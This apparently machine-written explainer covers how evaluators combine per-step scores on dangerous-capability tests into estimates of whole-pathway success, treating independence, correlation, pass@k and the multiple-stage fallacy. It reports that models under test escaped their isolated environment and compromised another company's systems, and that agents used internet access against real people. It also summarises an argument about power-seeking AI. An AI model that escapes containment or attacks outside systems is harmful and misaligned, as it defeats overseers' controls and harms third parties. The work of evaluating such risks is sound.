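# Estimating whole-pathway success from scores on the individual steps

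## What does it mean to combine step scores into a pathway estimate?

A harmful project usually takes several steps, which together form a pathway to a defined harmful outcome. Someone who wants to steal data from a company's network, for example, has to learn about the target, get in, keep that access, reach the right machines and take the data out. Failure at any step can end the attempt. Evaluators, who test AI systems for dangerous abilities, often test a system on one step at a time. They then have to estimate from the separate results how likely someone using the system would be to complete the whole pathway.

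Several methods estimate whole-pathway success from step scores, most of them borrowed from older fields such as nuclear power, where engineers judge the safety of a plant from the reliability of its parts. The methods can give very different estimates from the same scores, and much of the difference comes from whether they account for what the steps have in common. An AI system that writes good code uses that ability at several steps (a shared skill), and a badly defended target makes several steps easier (shared difficulty). In both cases, the system's success at one step is evidence that it will succeed at the next.

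### Why evaluators test the steps separately

Whole-pathway tests take a long time to build. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, needed five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then broke into it in all 12 runs, so the network can no longer distinguish that model from a stronger one. Running the test was cheap, at a median of $168 per solution, but computing costs are a problem for other testers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes security benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) becoming too expensive as bigger tests use more compute. It also describes outside researchers who share one rate-limited connection to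 a model and hit its usage cap.

Short tasks on single steps fit such limits better. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, chose benchmarks as their main evidence partly for this reason. Benchmarks are inexpensive and work across many systems, whereas red-teaming (experts trying to draw harmful behaviour out of a model) and trials with human participants produce findings that apply to one model and soon go out of date.

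Some pathways should not be run from end to end, because measuring performance on a task with real harmful potential, such as developing a biological weapon, raises its own ethical and security problems (*Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, 2026). Cyber evaluations showed these problems in practice in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes agents that used their internet access during a cyber evaluation to act against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and was able to resume most evaluation work around the start of October. In biology, evaluators often use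 written questions instead of the real task. The questions in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cover five stages of creating a biological threat, from ideation to release.

Separate results for each step also show where a system would help an attacker most, which a single figure for the whole attack cannot do. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) drew seven typical attack chains from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They identified the stages that are hardest for attackers and focused their tests on those, so that defenders would know where to spend their money.

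Splitting a pathway has drawbacks, though, which Murray and colleagues set out. An expert judging whether a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on everything known about how often they do. Experts asked about narrow sub-steps may each picture a different attack, so their combined figures may not describe any attack that could actually happen. Any list of sub-steps will also leave out routes that the broader judgement might have covered. These problems arise before anyone chooses a rule for combining the figures, so a finer split is not automatically more accurate.

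### Why a decision needs a figure for the whole

People who decide whether to release a model, or what safeguards to demand, want to know about harm. For CSIS, a capability matters by how much closer it moves a particular actor to a specified harmful outcome. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected yearly harm from a pathway as

expected harm = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

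The middle term describes the whole pathway, so the score on a single step can't replace it. If an analyst underestimates it by a factor of two, the harm estimate will be too low by the same factor. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI similarly requires developers to estimate "the probability and severity of harm", in words or in numbers, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes test results and risk modelling as inputs to that estimate. Company capability thresholds, the levels at which a developer promises stronger safeguards, also sometimes refer to a whole outcome, such as automating cyber operations end to end.

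At least one developer tests only part of the pathway. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company's framework in which the threat scenarios "describe an essential part of the end-to-end pathway" and the tests measure whether the model uniquely enables that part. This is a reasonable way to rule out that a model enables the whole pathway, provided the part really is essential, because an actor who cannot do it cannot finish. A model that does enable the part is much weaker evidence that the whole pathway is achievable, since its user may still fail at another step.

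### From a step score to a step probability

A step score is a result on tests of one step, such as the share of tasks solved. A step probability is the chance that the step succeeds in one real attempt by a stated actor using a stated AI system. The pathway probability is the chance that one attempt succeeds at everything the outcome requires. Tests do not measure either probability directly.

Part of the gap between score and probability is sampling error. Anterola and colleagues note that 2 successes in 10 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 0.03 to 0.56. The rest is harder to quantify because most tests use proxy tasks. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) defines these as tasks that are feasible to test and on which performance correlates with the ability of concern. A model that answers written questions about a laboratory stage, for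 example, has not carried the stage out. Murray and colleagues use expert judgement to estimate the probability from the score. They name the hardest benchmark task a hypothetical model can solve and ask experts how likely a given group would be to manage the step with that model's help.

A pathway estimate also has to specify who is making the attempt and against what target. The same model may add little for a state agency and a great deal for a novice, and the target may be a small firm or a hardened network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports success in every completed run, but the models worked without human help, with their cyber safeguards disabled, against one particular network. The success rate for a member of the public using the released product could be far lower.

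Scores also depend on the number of attempts allowed. Evaluators often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and a score that allows ten attempts is not comparable with one that allows a single attempt. The computing budget for each run also affects the score. On The Last Ones, an earlier AISI simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, success kept rising with the budget and showed no plateau. Anterola and colleagues conclude that a threshold with no stated budget is implicitly more permissive at higher compute.

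### Probability, independence and correlation

A probability here is a long-run share. A step probability of 0.5 means that the step succeeds in about half of a large number of comparable attempts. A conditional probability is the same kind of share within a narrower group, such as the attempts in which an earlier step succeeded.

Suppose evaluators test a system on two steps against each of 100 targets. Where the first step fails, they give the system whatever success would have provided, so that they can test the second step on every target. Each step succeeds on 50 targets. If the second step succeeds on 25 of the 50 targets where the first did, its conditional probability of success given success at the first is 25/50, or 0.5, the same as its overall rate. The two steps are then independent, meaning that success at one does not change the chance of success at the other. Both steps succeed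 on 25 of the 100 targets, which matches the product of their success rates, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

If some targets are poorly defended throughout, the second step might succeed on 40 of the 50 targets where the first did. Its conditional probability is then 0.8, and both steps succeed on 40 targets in 100, but the two overall rates still multiply to 0.25. Correlation measures how much the steps tend to succeed and fail together, on a scale from −1 to 1 with 0 for independent steps. Here it is 0.6. If targets with weak outer defences tended to have strong inner ones, both steps might succeed on only 10 targets. The correlation would then be −0.6, and an estimate of 0.25 would be far too high.

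An evaluator who tested the steps on separate sets of targets would expect step scores of 0.5 and 0.5 in all three cases. The evaluator therefore couldn't tell from those scores whether the pathway's true success rate was 0.10 or 0.40.

### One pathway, several answers

The running example is an invented intrusion with five necessary steps. One actor, using one AI system, makes one attempt on a target drawn from a stated group. Each figure is a step's average probability of success across that group, regardless of what happened at the other steps. We assume the scores were converted to probabilities perfectly, so any disagreement comes only from how the probabilities are combined.

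| Step (category only) | Average step probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reconnaissance | 0.9 | 0.900 |
| 2. Initial access | 0.9 | 0.810 |
| 3. Persistence | 0.8 | 0.648 |
| 4. Movement through the network | 0.6 | 0.389 |
| 5. Action on the objective | 0.5 | 0.194 |

Multiplying all five averages gives the independent product, 0.194, or about 19 successes in 100 attempts. This assumes that success at one step is unrelated to success at the others. The chain rule instead multiplies each step's probability *given success at all earlier steps*, and it is exact even when the steps are related. Anterola and colleagues use the chain rule to define their pathway probability, but separate tests rarely provide these conditional probabilities.

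The weakest-link rule uses the lowest step probability as the estimate for the pathway, here 0.5. It assumes that an actor who can manage the hardest step can probably manage the rest. This estimate is more than two and a half times the result of multiplying the same five probabilities as if the steps were independent.

An all-steps threshold counts the pathway as within reach only if every step score passes a set mark. It gives a pass or fail rather than a probability. The example narrowly passes with the mark at 0.5. With the mark at 0.6, it fails because of step 5 alone.

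A fault tree is a diagram that shows how basic events combine to produce an outcome. It joins events with AND gates, where every input must occur, and OR gates, where any one is enough. This suits pathways with alternative routes. For example, an attacker might gain initial access by deceiving an employee or exploiting a software flaw, but a plain list of five steps gives initial access one number without distinguishing the two routes.

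A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables and arrows in which each variable has a probability given the variables that point to it. The actor's skill or the target's defences can be a variable with arrows to several steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a study by SaferAI, the organisation behind Murray and colleagues' method, uses such a network to estimate the probability of a successful attack. To fill in a network like this, the analyst needs the five averages and also an estimate of how strongly each step depends on the shared variable.

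None of these methods can correct for mismatched inputs. If the tests of step 5 had allowed two independent tries instead of one, its score would have been 0.75 and the independent product would have risen to 0.292, even though the AI system was the same.

How much the choice of method matters depends on what the estimate is for. One use is to rule out a danger. Goemans and colleagues do this with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a risk is acceptable. They argue that if a system fails at proxy tasks drawn from the easiest harmful scenarios, harder scenarios are unlikely to be a concern. They avoid a numerical risk threshold because it would suggest a rigour nobody can yet deliver, and they warn that combined scores may understate a system's full real-world ability because of interaction effects. The other use is to estimate the size of a risk, so that people can compare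 it with other risks or with a legal limit. Murray and colleagues defend numbers for this purpose because numbers can be shown to be wrong. A forecast of "significantly" more damage is hard to refute, but if a predicted tenfold rise never appears in the yearly figures, analysts have a reason to revise the model.

An estimate used to rule out a danger should be one that the true probability is very unlikely to exceed, so it must not be too low. When the estimate is used to size a danger, an overestimate is also harmful because it draws money and attention away from larger risks. If the true pathway probability in the example were 0.4, the independent product would be less than half the true value and would mislead in both uses. The weakest-link figure of 0.5 would be a quarter too high but still safe for ruling out the danger.

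## When is it correct to multiply step probabilities?

Multiplying step probabilities gives the exact pathway probability when each one is the chance of success among attempts that succeeded at every earlier step. If the probabilities are instead averages from separate tests, their product equals the pathway probability only under conditions that real pathways often don't meet.

### The chain rule and the independent product

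Write S1 for success at step 1, S2 for success at step 2 and so on, and read the upright bar as "given". For a pathway of n steps, the chain rule is

P(all steps succeed) = P(S1) × P(S2 | S1) × P(S3 | S1 and S2) × … × P(Sn | success at all earlier steps)

The independent product leaves out the conditions:

independent product = P(S1) × P(S2) × P(S3) × … × P(Sn)

The chain rule follows from counting. Suppose 900 of 1,000 attempts succeed at step 1, and 837 of those 900 also succeed at step 2. The two probabilities are 900/1,000 and 837/900. Multiplying them cancels the 900 and leaves 837/1,000, the share of attempts that succeeded at both steps. The counts for later steps cancel in the same way, no matter how closely the steps are related.

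The table below adds conditional probabilities to the running example. They are invented, but they are compatible with the averages.

| Step | Average probability | Probability given success so far | Attempts still succeeding, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reconnaissance | 0.9 | 0.90 | 900 |
| 2. Initial access | 0.9 | 0.93 | 837 |
| 3. Persistence | 0.8 | 0.88 | 737 |
| 4. Movement through the network | 0.6 | 0.75 | 552 |
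| 5. Action on the objective | 0.5 | 0.72 | 398 |
| Product | 0.194 | 0.398 | |

Here the chain rule gives about twice the estimate that assumes independent steps. The conditional probabilities are higher than the averages because attempts that reach the later steps tend to be against weakly defended targets.

An analyst who reports the independent product as the pathway probability makes three assumptions:

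- Every step on the list is necessary. If an intruder can finish so quickly that persistence is unnecessary, the product of the other four steps is 0.243, and 0.194 is too low.
- The list leaves out no route to the outcome. An attacker who fails along the listed route may succeed along another, which again makes the product too low. (Leaving out a necessary step makes it too high.)
- Each average also holds among the attempts that have succeeded so far.

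Using conditional probabilities removes the need for the last assumption, but the chain rule still depends on a correct list of steps.

Conditional probabilities take more work to measure than averages. Evaluators have to test all the steps on the same targets and record the results for each target, so that they can calculate the success rate at step 4 only where steps 1 to 3 succeeded. They also have to decide what the system carries forward from the earlier steps. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave language models pairs of unrelated mathematics problems. Across four DeepSeek models, success on the second problem averaged 36.2% when the prompt contained nothing about the first, and 57.2% when it contained an answer to the first. The prompts also differed in their instructions, so the extra context may not explain the whole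 gap. Even so, testing a step by itself may poorly estimate how the same system performs after completing earlier steps.

If each of n steps succeeds with probability at least q after every possible successful history, the chain rule guarantees that all n succeed with probability at least qⁿ, even if the steps aren't independent. Liu and colleagues use this argument for a process that checks each result, keeps it if it passes and otherwise tries again. In their hypothetical example of 100 steps, each try has a 50% chance of rejection, a step allows up to 12 tries, and at most 2 in 10,000 accepted results are wrong. The whole process then succeeds with probability above 0.956. For an attack, the minimum probability q is hard to establish because it has to hold even against the best-defended target that an attempt could reach.

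### How small errors compound

In a long pathway, modest differences between step probabilities produce large differences in the overall probability of success. Ten steps at 0.90 each give 0.35, while ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60.

| Probability at each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.031 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
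| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Errors in the step probabilities multiply in the same way. If an analyst sets all ten probabilities 10% too high, the product will be 2.6 times too high. If errors of that size are randomly high or low, they partly cancel, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.35. Errors with a common cause are therefore much more damaging. For instance, if all the test tasks are a little easier than the real ones, they raise every step score.

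Sampling error alone can be substantial. Suppose evaluators estimate each step in the running example from ten runs. The independent product will average 0.194, but its standard error (the typical distance of an estimate from its average) will be about 0.09, nearly half of that average. Most of this uncertainty comes from steps 4 and 5, because an error of 0.05 is a larger fraction of 0.5 than of 0.9. Evaluators with a limited budget should therefore use any extra runs on the steps with the lowest scores. More runs will not correct for a missing route or a false assumption of independence.

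### Why pass@k scores must not be multiplied

A pass@k score needs only one success in k attempts. Multiplying the pass@k scores of separate steps therefore gives credit when one attempt succeeds at step 1 and a different attempt succeeds at step 2, even though a real attempt at the pathway has to succeed at both.

If two independent steps each succeed half the time and two attempts are allowed, each step tested separately has a pass@2 of 0.75, because both tries fail only a quarter of the time. Multiplying these scores gives 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. A single run completes both steps with probability 0.25, so at least one of two full runs succeeds with probability 1 − 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.4375. The difference of 0.125 is the chance that one run succeeds only at step 1 and the other only at step 2.

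Liu and colleagues give the general result. For two independent steps with success rates a and b strictly between 0 and 1, and for any k of at least 2,

1 − (1 − ab)^k < [1 − (1 − a)^k] × [1 − (1 − b)^k]

The left side is the chance that at least one full run succeeds, and the right side is the product of the steps' pass@k scores. The gap can be large on a long pathway. With ten independent steps at 0.5 each and ten attempts, the product of the pass@10 scores is 0.99, but the chance of at least one complete success in ten runs is about 0.01. In the running example with three attempts, the product is 0.81 and the chance of a complete success is 0.48, if the steps are independent.

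Multiplying pass@k scores is correct if an attacker can save progress after each step and has k fresh, independent tries at the next one. In the two-step case, this gives 0.5625. Some real pathways allow such retries. For example, a programmer can rewrite a faulty tool many times without losing earlier work. But an intruder who triggers an alarm may lose access to the network and face stronger defenses next time. Evaluators should allow retries at the steps where a real actor could make them, and count a single try at the others.

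The usual formula for converting a pass@k score to a single-attempt success rate, 1 − (1 − pass@k)^(1/k), holds for one task with independent attempts, but it can be badly wrong for a score averaged over many tasks. For example, if a system always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, its pass@1 and pass@10 are both 0.5, but applying the formula to the pass@10 score gives a single-attempt rate of 0.07.

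Results on paired problems show the same difficulty in the other direction. Liu and colleagues counted a success only when one run solved both problems. The average success rate over eight models was 8.2% with one run and 33.3% with the largest number of runs (32 for one model and 128 for the others). If every pair had an 8.2% chance of success in every run, 32 runs would have solved 94% of pairs. Sampling settings differed between the single runs and the larger batches, but much of the shortfall probably comes from pairs that a model fails almost every time. Evaluators can avoid this guesswork by reporting single-attempt results for each task.

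### Probabilities that people judge

Some pathways have no test results, so analysts supply the probabilities by judgement, as experts do for parts of the cyber risk models. Each number is then a degree of belief. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, explain that an analyst's beliefs must be consistent with one another, but that two analysts can both be consistent and still disagree. In many studies of nuclear terrorism, analysts use event trees, laying out a plot as a sequence of events and multiplying the conditional probabilities along each branch. Estimates of the yearly chance of an attack still range from one in three billion to more than one in two.

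The lowest figure comes from political scientist John Mueller's *The Atomic Terrorist* (2008), which lists twenty barriers a group would have to overcome to build and detonate a nuclear bomb. If the group has an even chance at each barrier, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. Mueller thought a one-in-three chance at each barrier was more realistic, which lowers the odds to one in about 3.5 billion. His calculation is for a single attempt, but Downes and Hobbs treat the result as a yearly probability.

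Mueller applies the same odds at the last barrier as at the first, which is hard to defend. A group that had passed fifteen barriers at one in three each would have beaten odds of 14 million to one. An observer would sensibly conclude that the group was unusually capable, or that the barriers were easier to pass than they had looked, and would raise their estimate of its chances at the remaining five. The overall estimate is very sensitive to the probabilities used at each barrier. If the conditional probabilities average 0.84, the chance of passing all twenty barriers is 3%.

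Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher, reached a figure of that size with a different breakdown. His model, as described on the nuclear weapons policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2007), assumes two plausible terrorist groups and gives a risk of just over 3% a year. Mueller's odds are per attempt rather than per year, but this explains almost none of the disagreement, because terrorists would have to make about 100 million attempts a year for his odds to produce the same yearly risk. Bunn's inputs also rest on little evidence. Downes and Hobbs point out that the estimates for black-market purchases, a 30% yearly chance that a group tries and a 20% chance that it succeeds, are based on two groups, neither of which obtained nuclear material. They conclude that numerical estimates of nuclear terrorism are misleading, and that the models are more useful for finding out where analysts disagree.

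Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applied the chain rule to the risk of catastrophe from AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considers systems that carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power. His argument has six premises about the period before 2070, and he estimates the probability of each assuming the earlier ones are true.

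| Premise | Probability given the premises above |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% |
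| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit all six premises, and warns that the numbers are unstable. The result ranged from about 1% with low-end values to about 40% with high-end values. By May 2022 Carlsmith's overall estimate had risen above 10%. An increase of that size does not require a large change in any single probability, because raising each of the first five by 15% (for example, from 40% to 46%) doubles the product.

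### The charge of a multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics think this method tends to give estimates that are too low. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called the problem the multiple-stage fallacy: someone lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies them, and gets a low probability for almost any outcome. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which comes to about 2% overall. By March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance that Trump would pass the other two, but prediction markets put the chance at 74%.

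Part of the criticism is that forecasters treat optional stages as required. Silver's last stage was a contest at the party convention, which Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes never took place because Trump had already won enough delegates. Removing a 50% stage doubles the estimate. Carlsmith adds a point or two to correct for the same problem. The correction is small because most of the catastrophes Carlsmith has in mind would involve all six premises.

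A more serious difficulty is that forecasters do not fully account for the condition that the earlier steps have succeeded. To judge the fifth stage properly, Silver had to imagine a world in which Trump had already succeeded at the first four, and consider what else would be true in it. Yudkowsky argues that people revise their beliefs much less when they imagine a surprise than when they see one. A commenter on the same post gives the example of cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival. If someone thinks the freezing and storage are very unlikely to go well, then success at that stage would suggest that cryonics has become a large and competent industry, which would make most of the later stages more likely too.

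In the Silver case, keeping the 50% figures for the first four stages and using the market's 74% for the last two together raises the forecast from 1.6% to 4.6%, which is nearly three times as high but still low. Arbital accepts that a low forecast in August 2015 may have been reasonable, since the nomination surprised many people. Traders in March also knew more than just that Trump had passed four stages. We can't tell from one striking outcome how often the method fails.

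The remaining part of the charge is that people are reluctant to assign high probabilities. If an outcome with a true probability of 0.8 is divided into twenty steps, the steps must average 0.989. That looks overconfident, and a cautious judge who gives every step 0.9 ends up with 0.12. Yudkowsky warns that the more a person has read about overconfidence, the more tempted they will be to lower their estimates in this way. A sceptic who wants a low answer can also get one by adding steps.

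Carlsmith discusses all these risks and replies that avoiding stages is also risky, because someone who forecasts a conclusion directly, or reduces the argument to very few premises, can overlook how many conditions must hold for it to be true. Carlsmith also reworked the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only a weak check, because Carlsmith was trying to keep the versions consistent and was used to thinking in six premises.

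Other replies defend the practice itself. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post quoted a participant in the Good Judgement Project, a large forecasting tournament, who recalled that its top forecasters used such breakdowns all the time, though this is only one person's memory. Another commenter objected that the name blurs the difference between reasoning in stages and making mistakes while doing so. This objection is a good one, because the chain rule is a theorem, so a bad answer must come from a bad list of stages or bad probabilities. Yudkowsky had singled out a cryonics estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman as an egregious case. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, took Yudkowsky to be describing a way to get a prediction wrong, and some commenters saw no evidence that Kaufman had made the errors Yudkowsky described.

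It can be hard to tell whether someone has made these mistakes, as a later dispute shows. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog used five stages to estimate a 2.6% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI. The blogger knew of the fallacy and said that each figure was conditional on the earlier stages. Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, replied that someone can say this without having actually conditioned the figures. Harms objected in particular to the blogger's appeal to general uncertainty about each step, because a default figure is not adjusted for what the earlier steps have established.

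Harms illustrated this by applying the method to survival instead of disaster. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, and a forecaster with no special knowledge of any one year gives each a 99% chance of survival. Multiplying these gives a 37% chance of surviving all hundred years, and so a 63% chance of disaster. The forecaster can get an alarming or a reassuring number by choosing which outcome to treat as having many requirements.

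Listing alternative routes creates the opposite bias, as the forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* suggests in its title. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give about a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. If the true chance for each is 1%, the combined chance is only about 10%. An analyst who corrects a pathway estimate by adding every route that comes to mind can therefore push it too high, especially if the same obstacle blocks several of them.

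### What experiments on compound events found

People tend to overestimate the chance that several things all happen. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel offered people a choice between betting that they would draw a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red, and betting that they would draw red seven times running, with replacement, from a bag in which 90% were red. Most preferred the run of seven, although its probability is 48% and the single draw's is 50%. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman later explained this as anchoring, in which people start from the 90% chance of a single draw and do not adjust far enough downwards.

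Tversky and Kahneman found a related error among professional forecasters in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone. The invasion gave forecasters a plausible reason for the suspension.

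These results count against the advice never to reason in stages, but they do not refute Yudkowsky's argument about the multiple-stage fallacy. Bar-Hillel's participants knew the probability of each independent draw but judged the combined probability by feel, and multiplying would have corrected their error. Yudkowsky criticises people who do multiply, but whose estimates for the separate stages are too low. A direct judgement of a whole pathway may therefore be too high, and the product of judged steps too low. Analysts can make both estimates and look for the reason when they differ widely.

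### How finely to divide a pathway

The number of steps affects the result most when each step gets a default probability. Mueller allowed one chance in three at each of twenty barriers, which gives 1 in 3.5 billion. If he had grouped the same barriers into five and kept one chance in three for each, the result would have been 1 in 243. The terrorists' task is the same in both calculations, so the estimate mainly reflects how Mueller divided it into barriers.

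Splitting a measured step into parts can cause a similar error. In the running example, persistence has an average success probability of 0.8. Suppose evaluators split it into four parts that always succeed or fail together on a given target, so that each part scores 0.8. Multiplying the four scores gives 0.41 for persistence and lowers the independent product for the pathway from 0.194 to 0.10, even though the system and the targets have not changed. Each additional step requires another assumption of independence, so dividing a pathway more finely lowers the estimate whenever the parts tend to succeed together.

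Splitting a pathway into more steps helps when there is better evidence about the steps than about the whole. For example, an evaluator may have good tests of initial access and of movement through a network but no safe way to test a complete intrusion. Estimating the two steps separately makes use of those test results, which is particularly helpful if success at each step depends on different things. Splitting can also reveal a necessary step that a broad judgement had missed, and two analysts with different totals can see which step they disagree about.

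Splitting a step further makes the estimate worse if nobody can say anything distinct about the parts. The extra probabilities will be guesses, probably middling ones, and each adds its own error to the product. It is better then to merge steps that rely on the same abilities and test them as one task, because a joint test captures any connection between them. An analyst can also repeat the calculation with a coarser list of steps. If the answer changes greatly, the conditional probabilities are inconsistent, and the analyst should find out which of them is wrong before reporting either figure.

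## How do shared skills and shared difficulty bias the product?

Shared skills and shared difficulty tend to make steps succeed or fail together, so multiplying the steps' success rates as if they were independent gives too low an estimate for a single attempt. The estimate can be too high when an actor keeps trying the same target, or when success at one step makes a later step harder.

### Easy and hard targets

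Suppose half the targets in the running example are easy and half are hard. On any one target, success at one step does not change the chance of success at the others. The step averages are the same as before.

| Step | Easy target | Hard target | Average | Given success so far | Attempts still succeeding, out of 1,000 | Share of these on easy targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reconnaissance | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 900 | 56% |
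| 2. Initial access | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 820 | 61% |
| 3. Persistence | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 683 | 70% |
| 4. Movement through the network | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 490 | 87% |
| 5. Action on the objective | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 373 | 97% |
| Product | 0.727 | 0.019 | 0.194 | 0.373 | | |

Within each group the steps are independent, so multiplying is correct there. It gives 0.727 for easy targets and 0.019 for hard ones, and the pathway probability is the average of the two, 0.373. The independent product is about half as large because it is calculated by averaging over targets before multiplying. The correct order is to multiply for each kind of target and then average.

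The order matters because attempts on hard targets drop out along the way. When step 5 begins, 87% of the surviving attempts are on easy targets. The step 5 average of 0.5 is for an even mix of easy and hard targets, but the surviving attempts succeed at a rate of 0.76.

This happens only when the steps share difficulty. If the two groups differed only at step 5 and had the average rates at every other step, the pathway probability would be exactly 0.194. Other patterns with the same averages can give different results. For example, the conditional probabilities in the previous section also matched these averages, but their product was 0.398.

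### Retries and the choice of target

The same figures give very different results over several attempts, depending on whether the actor stays with one target or moves on to others. The table assumes that each attempt runs the whole pathway from the start and that targets do not become more alert.

| Attempts | Using the independent product | All on one randomly drawn target | A fresh target each time |
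|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.99 |

Multiplying the step scores as if the steps were independent underestimates the chance of success in a single attempt. It overestimates the chance of at least one success in four or more attempts on the same target, because a hard target stays hard on every attempt. Ten attempts almost always include a success if the target is easy, but only 17% of the time if it is hard.

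A failure is also evidence that the target is hard. After one failed attempt on a randomly drawn target, the next attempt on it has a 0.17 chance of success, and after two failures the chance is 0.07. Switching to a fresh target restores the chance to 0.37. A criminal group that will rob anyone can switch targets, but a spy agency that wants one ministry's files cannot. An evaluator estimating the yearly number of victims therefore needs a different column from one estimating the risk to a single organisation.

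An actor who can recognise easy targets in advance does even better, with a 0.73 chance of succeeding on the first attempt, nearly four times the independent product. Step scores averaged over a random sample of targets would badly understate the threat from such an actor.

The mix of targets in the tests matters as much. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates how often each task comes up from how often a given agent solves it, and points out that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix. If only one real target in five were easy, the pathway probability would be 0.16, but evaluators who tested on an even mix would still report 0.37, however many runs they made. Difficulty also depends on the system, so evaluators cannot assume that the targets that are easy or hard for one model will be the same for the next.

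### Uncertainty about the system's skill

Now suppose that all targets are alike, but the evaluators are uncertain about the AI system. They tested it on proxy tasks and cannot tell whether it is strong, with the step probabilities in the "easy" column, or weak, with those in the "hard" column. They consider the two equally likely.

The chance that a single attempt succeeds is again 0.373, because the arithmetic is identical. But the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, each on a fresh target, is 0.59 instead of 0.99. Every attempt uses the same system, so moving to a new target doesn't help if the system is weak. The long-run success rate will be either 0.73 or 0.02, not 0.37. An evaluator should report both possibilities, since a better test could establish which is true.

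Skill creates dependence between steps when it varies from one attempt to the next or when the analyst is unsure of it. If skill is constant and known exactly, it creates no dependence, because the step averages already include its effect.

The actor's ability may vary too. A description such as "a novice with a laptop" covers people of very different ability, and a person who is good at one step will often be good at the next. If a different novice makes each attempt, ability behaves like target difficulty in the first table, with a new draw each time, but if one novice makes all ten attempts, ability behaves like uncertainty about the system.

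### What one step leaves behind for the next

Steps can also affect one another directly. Careful reconnaissance gives an intruder better information for later steps, and careless work leaves errors that the system may build on. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) collects several such findings. In SWE-agent, a tool with which a language model edits software, GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Some of that drop may come from shared difficulty, since edits fail more often in awkward files. Accuracy at later steps also fell in experiments that inserted wrong answers into a model's earlier output. These experiments are better evidence of a direct effect, because the researchers decide where the errors go.

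The bias depends on the state from which evaluators start each test. If they start each step from the state that real successes at the earlier steps would leave, each score estimates the probability of success given those earlier successes, and multiplying the scores is correct. If they average over all runs, including those where an earlier step went wrong, the score is too low for attempts that are still on track. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about early errors, which lower the average for later steps and so make the product underestimate the chance of complete success.

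Many evaluations instead start each step from a clean state, so the product can be too high or too low. A clean start leaves out useful context from earlier steps, which may partly explain why the models in Liu and colleagues' experiment did better when the prompt contained an answer to an earlier problem. It also leaves out the alarms, broken files and mistaken assumptions that a real intruder would have accumulated.

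### Why positive covariance puts the true value above the product

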